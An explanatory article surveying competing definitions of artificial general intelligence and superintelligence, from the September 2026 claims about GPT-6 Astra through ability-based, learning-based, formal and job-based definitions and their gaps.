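# Defining artificial general intelligence by scientific research or by job replacement

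## What the terms AGI and superintelligence are meant to name

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all domains. Definitions of AGI differ on how good the system has to be, how wide the range of tasks has to be and what would count as a test. Definitions of superintelligence differ on whether to compare the AI with the best individual, a large group or all of humanity. These differences drew wide attention in September 2026, when two of the industry's best-known executives announced that AGI was here.

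### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra might turn out to be the model that marked the arrival of AGI, and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there," with the caveat that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", which Revell (2026) tied to the Astra launch in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

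Neither man gave a definition. Brockman came close to explaining why in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said that people have their own definitions, that AGI is "almost this blurry thing", and that OpenAI had once expected a point in time that everyone would recognise, but it had not happened that way. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That forecast is about other people's thresholds and leaves his own unstated. At the launch he told reporters that he would "leave it up to the reader to decide", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

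TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* traces a similar, earlier declaration by Huang to March 2026, when he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and said that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call in August, he called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. That last remark is hard to interpret, because most people would describe intelligence limited to certain tasks as narrow rather than general.

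Critics answered within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic of the industry's claims, who replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, collected two further objections. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive capabilities and expected Astra to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, argued that no definition or measure is stable enough to judge Astra by, so she did not believe it was AGI. If she is right that there is no stable definition, nobody can say that Astra falls short of AGI either.

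On 10 September the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, tried to do the checking that the two executives had skipped. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares the public evidence about Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The long and varied list includes the Lovelace test, which requires a system to make something that its designers cannot explain, and the coffee test, which requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. It also includes Atari games, robot benchmarks and crash rates for self-driving cars. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage contributed ten demanding tasks, with success at eight or more counting as strong evidence of generality.

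Astra's results were impressive and uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning between requests. These percentages are on different scales, so their average would not show how far Astra is from human level.

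The comparison did establish that Astra is strong on many things that researchers have at some time proposed as signs of general intelligence. But the table has only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace test, and nobody had evaluated Astra directly on several other dimensions. The society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the society wrote.

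The comparison could not settle whether Astra is AGI. The society wrote that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and a table of proposals gives no rule for combining them. A system with no body fails the coffee test, but whether that matters depends on the definition of AGI. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, had cautioned that even a perfect score on the test would not prove AGI.

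### Where the term came from

The earliest commonly cited definition of AGI comes from a 1997 conference paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. It describes AI systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, repeats this wording. Gubrud's definition requires likeness to the brain, a capacity to learn and usefulness at work, while most later definitions keep only one of these.

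The phrase caught on a little later and for another reason. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, some computer scientists felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks, the main example being Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov. They wanted a name for the field's older ambition, according to Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. In the same article, Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term less fondly, as a way to divide researchers into those pursuing the real thing and those supposedly wasting their time. Ben Goertzel, one of the pioneers, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". Shane Legg, another early advocate of the term, later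 co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory.

As the term AGI spread, the range of tasks it covered narrowed. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Robots still struggled with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell observes that common definitions then dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. If the term still covered the older range of tasks, a demonstration of Astra filling in spreadsheets would be much weaker evidence of AGI.

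Companies gave the term AGI consequences that it had never had in the journals. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", and Microsoft researchers announced in 2023 that they had seen "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. AGI was also once a contractual trigger for OpenAI, but Brockman told reporters in September that it no longer was and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Android Authority. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now calls it an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agreed with that description but told Information Age that the term is far from meaningless to a company that has to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Huang sells the chips. These financial interests don't make their claims false, but they are a good reason to want AGI defined before a company announces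 that it has achieved it.

### Breadth and level

Part of the disagreement over Astra comes from confusing breadth, the range of tasks a system can handle, with level, how well it handles them. The two vary independently. Musser's example of a superhuman but narrow machine is the pocket calculator, which nobody can match at arithmetic but which can do nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text, could attempt almost any task that can be put into words, but they did most of them badly.

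To someone who cares mainly about breadth, AGI has already existed for several years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds this view and argued for it in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig. Their evidence was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting text well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so in their view a system that masters language also learns much else. Someone who reserves the term for expert performance in most fields will reject their conclusion, even if they agree on all the facts about the models.

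Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg, turned the two quantities into a grid in 2023. They separated narrow systems from general ones and graded each kind on a scale from no AI through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". They rated the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini available at the time as emerging AGI, meaning equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better over a wide range of non-physical tasks. The grid makes AGI a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question. But as Scientific American noted, the paper does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to set the human benchmark.

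Superintelligence requires a very high level of ability, but it also requires breadth, since otherwise a calculator would qualify. The early AGI researchers expected machines to move from AGI to superintelligence fairly quickly because, in Goertzel's words, "the human level is an arbitrary point". People now use the two terms partly interchangeably. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people say AGI when they mean what he would call superintelligence. The consultancy Forrester makes a similar complaint about Marcus, saying that several of his ten tasks look like tests of superintelligence. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived can therefore be disagreeing about which term to use.

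Some objections fit on neither scale. Joscha Bach, another of the pioneers, declines to call today's models "general" because they need the whole internet to learn what they know, whereas he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less. His objection concerns how a system acquires its abilities. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. Anyone writing a definition also has to decide whether speed counts towards level, and Gubrud included it in his.

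### Capability, use and effect

A definition also has to specify whether it is about capability, use or effect. Capability is what work a system can do. Use is how much of that work people actually give it. Effect is what changes as a result, such as profits or economic growth.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by capability, as systems that "outperform" humans. Huang based his argument in March on use, citing the popularity of AI agents. The METR briefing lists several definitions based on effects, such as $100 billion in profits, a figure reported in 2024 as part of the dealings between Microsoft and OpenAI, or world economic growth of 10%. The related idea of transformative AI requires social change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

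An AI system's capability and its economic effect can differ greatly. Astra had its full capability on the day of its release, but only a limited set of organisations could use it, and it had no effect on the world economy. A capability definition might therefore date AGI to 3 September, while an effect definition would put it years later or never. A large economic effect can also come from a system with limited capability. A company could earn $100 billion from a mediocre chatbot with a billion users and plenty of advertising, and its accounts would be weak evidence about machine intelligence.

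Defining AGI by its economic effects does not require agreement on what intelligence is, and accountants and statisticians already count those effects. But the effects appear late, and prices, laws and business decisions make them a noisy measure. A government that wants a warning before AI changes the economy cannot use such a definition.

Ordinary verbs blur the distinction between what AI could do and what it has done. METR's working definition is AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". This could describe either a system capable of automating that work or an economy in which AI has already automated it, and the two might arrive decades apart.

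### How a definition can fail

Critics of a definition of AGI often call it meaningless or incoherent. They may be making any of three different complaints, and each requires a different fix.

A definition is contradictory if its conditions exclude one another. For example, a club open only to people who belong to no club can never have a member. The only way to fix such a definition is to drop one of its conditions.

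A definition is incomplete if the answer depends on something left unstated. "The station is ten minutes away" may be true by car and false on foot. Most of the criticism in September was about gaps of this kind. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson replied in Information Age by asking which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions and with what tools. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much the answer can depend on tools. An incomplete definition may be sound once someone fills the gaps, but different people may fill them differently and end up with different definitions under one name.

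A definition is off target if it gives a clear answer but the wrong things meet it. Defining AGI as a system that earns $100 billion in profits has this problem. The definition is consistent, and adding a year and an accounting standard would make it complete, but a mediocre chatbot that earned that much would meet it. More precision would not help, because it measures the wrong thing.

A blurry boundary is a smaller problem than any of these. "Bald" has no exact boundary in hairs, but people use the word without trouble because they agree about the clear cases. If AGI were merely "blurry", as Brockman calls it, there would be some dispute about Astra and little about the models well before or well after it. But the disagreement goes beyond a blurry boundary, since Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first language models and Walsh expects a child to find the holes in Astra.

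## Defining AGI by mental abilities or by learning

Many researchers define AGI without mentioning jobs or money. Some list the mental abilities that people have and ask whether a machine has them too. Others focus more on how efficiently a system learns something new than on what it can already do. The two standards can lead to different conclusions, since a system can know a great deal and still be slow to learn an unfamiliar game.

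### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition by abilities. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning both the breadth and the level of its abilities. The comparison is with one person, not with the combined knowledge of all educated people. The measure does not count physical skills or specialised professional know-how, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it does not directly predict automation.

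Hendrycks and colleagues turned that sentence into a test using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human cognition, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on ability tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others, and psychologists use these patterns to sort abilities into a hierarchy. General intelligence is at the top, followed by broad abilities such as reasoning and memory, then dozens of narrow abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the broad abilities to machines and gave each one 10% of the total score, so that no single strength could dominate. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

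Each ability's ten points are divided among narrower tasks. Within reasoning, for example, induction earns up to four points and adaptation one. A standard test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone. For memory storage, a grader might ask for a summary of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. There is no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes the measure harder to train for, but graders may disagree.

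| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

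In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) attribute GPT-5's gains mainly to better performance on images, audio and mathematics, and to a much larger context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. Retrieval scores did not improve, because both models scored zero on avoiding hallucinations, or confident falsehoods.

These scores are now old. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its AI scores from the 2025 table. Even updated scores would not reflect some later progress. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on research-level problems would not raise the mathematics score. This limit is deliberate, because the scores measure AI against an educated adult, not a great mathematician.

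The standard is also higher than a college degree implies. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension. Many graduates would lose points on calculus or musical judgement.

### What an average hides

A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in storing memories would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, describe the result as a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. Their co-author Adam Khoja forecasts a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. Even that model could be missing almost half the points for one ability.

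Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets strengths make up for weaknesses that would cripple a real mind. His alternative is a family of averages:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the score on ability *i*, *n* is the number of abilities and *p* controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. With *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The formula gives the geometric mean at *p* = 0 and approaches the lowest score as *p* goes to −∞. Fourati gives GPT-5 a score of 58% at *p* = 1, one point above the total in the table. The score drops to 50% at *p* = 0.5, 16% at *p* = 0 and zero at *p* = −1. Averaged over *p* from −1 to 1, GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

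The exact figures are not very reliable. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, and Fourati gets 16% only by replacing GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times smaller would halve the result. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, but percentages on unrelated scales can easily agree by chance. These problems don't undermine his objection to the plain average. How heavily a missing ability should count depends on what people want from the system, since a poor memory matters far more in a six-month project than in answering one question.

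It is also unclear when to count an ability as missing. Engineers can load an entire codebase into a model's context window instead of having it remember the code, or connect it to a search engine instead of having it recall facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail for work that builds up over weeks. A grader who counted a good filing system as memory would give a modern AI agent a much higher score than one who required changes to the model itself.

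Another objection is that human categories may not suit machines. CHC theory is based on correlations among people's test scores, and AI models' scores may not be correlated in the same way. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models on four benchmarks in 2023–2024, but only 64% after reasoning models were introduced. It also reports that models' rankings on human psychological tests did not match their rankings by behaviour on related practical tasks.

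The definition does not need the correlations if it is simply a checklist of things that educated people can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits it with fixing the list in advance, so that a system cannot pass by doing well on a favourable selection of abilities. But without the correlations, graders cannot infer one ability from another. Someone who can recall a list of words after an hour can probably recall a shopping list too, but a grader has to test a machine on both.

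### DeepMind's levels and the human yardstick

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, proposes a grid that defines most of its performance levels by percentiles of skilled adults. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so a translation system is compared with translators.

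Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have objected that the grid rates performance on several levels but breadth only as narrow or general, so a system that handles half of what people can do has no obvious place. The best reply is DeepMind's own later paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the narrow and general columns with a profile across ten faculties. The list overlaps with the CHC abilities but adds attention, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking.

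Burnell and colleagues propose that evaluators give a system a broad set of unpublished tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system could then be at the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning, and the difference would be visible because the results are not combined into a total. Burnell and colleagues did not score any real model. They judged existing tests inadequate, with large gaps for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

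The choice of human sample answers an objection raised in *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, January 2026). Majumdar argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference, because people differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreement on which tasks to use or how to combine the results. Burnell and colleagues specify a reference, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. In the terms used earlier, "human-level" is incomplete until someone names the sample, tasks and conditions.

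Even with the repair, a system's percentile depends on which people it is compared with. Most adults can only guess at what an X-ray shows, so beating the median adult at reading one is far easier than beating the median radiologist. Two laboratories using different samples could both report "50th percentile" for systems with very different abilities.

Majumdar's second argument is that people are not general. They do well at the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for and fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for a computer. He also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system as AGI. This can happen when the system barely clears the threshold and the new mix contains slightly more tasks it does badly. School exams have the same weakness, but they remain useful as long as everyone knows what was tested. Majumdar similarly recommends that anyone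 claiming AGI state the tasks, their frequencies, the measure of success and the resources allowed.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, the researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency at acquiring skills. His definition takes into account a system's initial knowledge, how much it practised and how far the new tasks differ from the ones it practised. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent. A skill acquired from enormous amounts of training data is therefore weak evidence of intelligence.

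ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* applies the idea to AGI, defining it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The first two ARC-AGI tests consist of visual puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few examples. The third, released in March 2026, has 135 small interactive environments with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the environment behaves, discover the goal and plan a route to it. The puzzles avoid language and outside knowledge, so training on a lot of text gives a system no advantage. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people that set the human baseline. Human testers could solve every environment.

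AI systems caught up quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. A year later, the winner scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

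Those scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The original GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter. Constantin (2026) concludes, in the words of her title, that *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The gap had not closed by November, and the order of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 depended on the harness. With the standard harness, they scored 70.3% and 79% respectively, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletters *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

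Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit that this awkwardly implies a model gains intelligence from its harness, as if a person became smarter by picking up a calculator. The comparison doesn't quite fit the adapter, because a calculator does part of the work, whereas the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, lets the model keep its own train of thought, which human players do without help. The higher score fairly measures the system, but not what the model can do from its notes alone.

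Chollet's definition is about efficiency, so the number of actions matters too. A high score, with or without the adapter's help, would mean little if a model reached it by trying everything. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But the action count measures only part of learning efficiency, because it leaves out Astra's training, which used far more data than any person could read.

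According to the AGI Society, ARC Prize cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as efficient learning of any skill a human can acquire, and 135 abstract puzzles test only a small sample of those skills. Failure is more informative than success, because a system that cannot learn a game that ordinary people pick up quickly lacks an ability that AGI requires.

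Critics can fairly complain that such a test lets its designers keep changing the standard for AGI indefinitely. ARC Prize replies that each new version is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so the tests have to advance as the systems do. The process would end when designers could no longer find a skill that people learn more efficiently than machines. Even then, AGI would be a well-supported conclusion rather than a test result, because nobody can check every skill.

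### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter removed humans from the definition altogether. In 2007 they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave it a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- π is the agent, meaning anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is one environment, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market.
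- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with total rewards capped at 1.
- *V* is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in environment μ.
- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence, the sum of its expected rewards after weighting each environment by 2 to the power −*K*(μ).

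Simpler environments get more weight. An environment that takes a 10-bit program to describe gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits gets about one in a million. An agent therefore scores well by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones, and a chess program that can do nothing else scores close to zero.

The most serious objection is that nobody can calculate the score. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, so a different language can change the weights. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that turning the definition into a test would take further work. The AGI Society's survey of proposals includes one attempt, a test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that generates interactive environments automatically and adapts to agents of different levels and speeds.

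Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, call the Legg-Hutter definition infeasible because no system with finite resources can perform strongly in every computable environment. But the definition doesn't require this. Its formula only adds up rewards, so an agent can fail in most complicated environments and still get a respectable score. The drawback of this flexibility is that the score, Υ, ranks agents by intelligence without showing which of them are AGI, since no value marks human level. Legg later helped write both of DeepMind's frameworks, which bring back the comparison with humans.

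### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, want to replace the term AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They define this as AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps in human abilities. Like Chollet, they care about learning, which they propose to measure by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. But their standard is above human level, so it is closer to superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI.

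Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialists. Evolution equipped humans to survive in the physical world, they say, and even the best humans do poorly at tasks outside that range. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, loses to ordinary chess software. They therefore conclude that a definition based on human abilities cannot be called general, and they reject the Hendrycks definition as inconsistent. They add that specialised systems should usually beat generalists, because a machine that divides fixed resources among more tasks has fewer for each.

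Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points can be true, because Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could do without those limits.

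The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it looks, because the Hendrycks definition does not contradict itself and a grader can apply it whether or not "general" is a good name for what it measures. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the name of a field's main goal influences what people build. That may be true, but it is a reason to change the name, which can be done without changing the test.

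Their own definition leaves "important" undefined. They fault OpenAI's definition because evaluators would need an ever-growing set of tasks. But to measure how quickly an adaptable intelligence learns, someone also has to decide which tasks are important enough for it to learn, and that list would grow too.

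## Defining AGI by economically valuable work

One way to decide which tasks are important enough to count is to look at what people are paid to do. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested this in a 2005 paper that Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes. He wanted to replace Turing's imitation game with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass by performing the jobs that people ordinarily hold. He would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably.

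Nilsson meant all kinds of jobs. His lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), list 22 examples from an American list of more than 1,500 jobs. Eight are plainly manual, including dishwasher, roofer's helper and small engine repairer, and several others, such as tour guide and security guard, must be done in person. A system that works only through a computer could do perhaps half of the 22.

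The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes the employment test as more demanding than the coffee test or Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the employment test was far too difficult. He replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of those jobs. No one person does all of them, however, so a machine that passed would match an ordinary worker in each job while covering the range of jobs done by the whole workforce. That standard is much higher than the one Hendrycks and colleagues set when they compare a machine with one educated adult.

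### What the charter sentence leaves open

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) found in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the wording has not changed since at least March 2019. The charter's definition sets a higher standard than Nilsson's test, since machines must outperform people instead of doing the job acceptably, but it covers less work, since they only have to do so at "most" of it.

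A definition that refers to "most" work needs a unit and a threshold. Work can be counted by its value, by the hours people spend on it or by the number of jobs. Jobs can be counted as occupations, which gives geographers the same weight as retail salespeople, or as positions, which gives the salespeople far more. "Most" ordinarily means more than half, but Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, recalls with some hesitation that OpenAI once suggested 80%.

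"Economically valuable work" could mean all paid work or only the part done at a computer. It could also include valuable unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children. The mix of jobs and prices changes over time, so the phrase needs a baseline date.

"Outperform humans" raises the question of which humans. A translation system might beat the typical translator and lose to the best one, and a good translator using the same system might beat both. Cost matters too. Few employers would say that a machine outperforms a bookkeeper if it is slightly more accurate and costs ten times as much, yet nothing in the charter sentence rules that out. (Some surveys of AI researchers do, by asking about machines that work better and more cheaply than people.)

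The charter doesn't specify how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need. A system that prepares tax returns is closer to a fast assistant if an accountant has to check every return, and closer to a colleague if the accountant checks one in a hundred. The charter also doesn't specify whether a person may choose the system's assignments, break them into steps or help when it gets stuck.

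An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A town has 1,000 workers. Of these, 400 work at computers and earn $90,000 a year on average, while 600 do physical work and earn $40,000. The town's total pay is therefore $60 million, of which $36 million goes to the computer workers. A new AI system does all 400 computer jobs better than the typical person who holds them, but it has no body and can do none of the physical ones. It beats the best worker in only a quarter of the computer jobs, and it costs less than the worker in only half of them. (Assume that average pay is the same in those groups as in computer jobs generally.)

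| How to count "most economically valuable work" | Share the system can do | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| By pay | 60% | Yes |
| By number of jobs | 40% | No |
| By pay, computer work only | 100% | Yes |
| By pay, where it beats the best worker | 15% | No |
| By pay, where it also costs less than the worker | 30% | No |

The system is AGI if work is counted by pay but not if it is counted by jobs, even though nobody disagrees about what it can do. With a threshold of 80%, it would also fail by pay unless physical work were excluded. All of these are fair readings of the same definition.

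The charter definition is therefore incomplete, and a longer one could fix this. METR's working definition fills some of the gaps by excluding physical work, setting an expert level and including complex projects that take months, but it still has no unit, cost or date.

People also change the definition without noticing when they paraphrase it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had defined AGI as a system able to perform most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as a human or better. The charter does not limit the work to cognitive tasks, and it requires a system to outperform humans, not just equal them. Fortune's version is a reasonable paraphrase of what many people take OpenAI to mean, but it is a noticeably easier test.

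### Why judge a machine by its work

Despite its gaps, the charter definition covers something people outside the field have reason to care about. A finance ministry that depends on income tax needs to know how much paid work machines could take over, and has much less use for their scores on working memory.

Defining AGI by work also avoids arguments about what happens inside the machine. A client can judge a drafted contract without deciding whether Goertzel is right about Astra's creativity or Bach is right about how much data a model should need.

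Work is also harder to fake than an exam. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, explains in a chapter for the OECD that test designers created human tests to tell people apart and assumed that everyone taking them has the basic features of human intelligence. A person who passes a law exam can almost certainly remember what a client said a few days earlier, but an AI system that passes may not. Months of legal work would expose this problem.

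*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* turns this into a procedure called the Turing-AGI Test. A judge designs several days of work that a remote employee could do at a computer. For example, the judge might train the system as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback while it takes calls. The system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human. Since the judge chooses the work, developers can't easily train a model for the test in advance. But most jobs last much longer than a few days, and one success at a call centre would be weak evidence that a system can do "most" work. The judge would need to test many jobs and have some rule for choosing them, which raises the question of units again.

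Davis also gives a reason to doubt any side-by-side comparison of machines with workers. New technology often changes the whole process instead of doing what people did before. Email, for example, took over much of the post office's business even though it can't deliver paper letters. A machine could similarly make a job unnecessary while failing every test of whether it can do that job.

### A separate machine for every job

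Marcus objects that the charter definition has nothing to do with generality. He imagines engineers automating every job one at a time, with a separate specialised system for each. He writes that this would be impressive but "would not reflect the General in Artificial General Intelligence". He prefers a definition he drew up in 2023, which Goertzel and Legg endorsed. It defines AGI as flexible and general intelligence, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's.

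An obvious reply is to require a single system, so that a thousand specialised programs from a thousand companies would no longer count as AGI. OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems", but a page about the company's structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, used "a highly autonomous system".

But a company could satisfy the singular by putting its thousand programs behind one chat window, adding a small program that sends each request to the right specialist, and selling the bundle under one name. Counting machines doesn't help either. Nilsson's slides quote Alan Turing's observation, which applies to any ordinary computer, that we do not need different machines for different jobs because "a single one will suffice" once somebody has programmed it for each job.

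A better fix would be to require that the system learn jobs its developers never prepared it for, with about as much training as a new employee gets. A general system might meet this requirement, but a bundle of specialized systems would not. The Turing-AGI Test has this feature, since the judge chooses the job and the training is part of the test. However, this adds a condition about learning, much like Chollet's, to a definition that was only about work.

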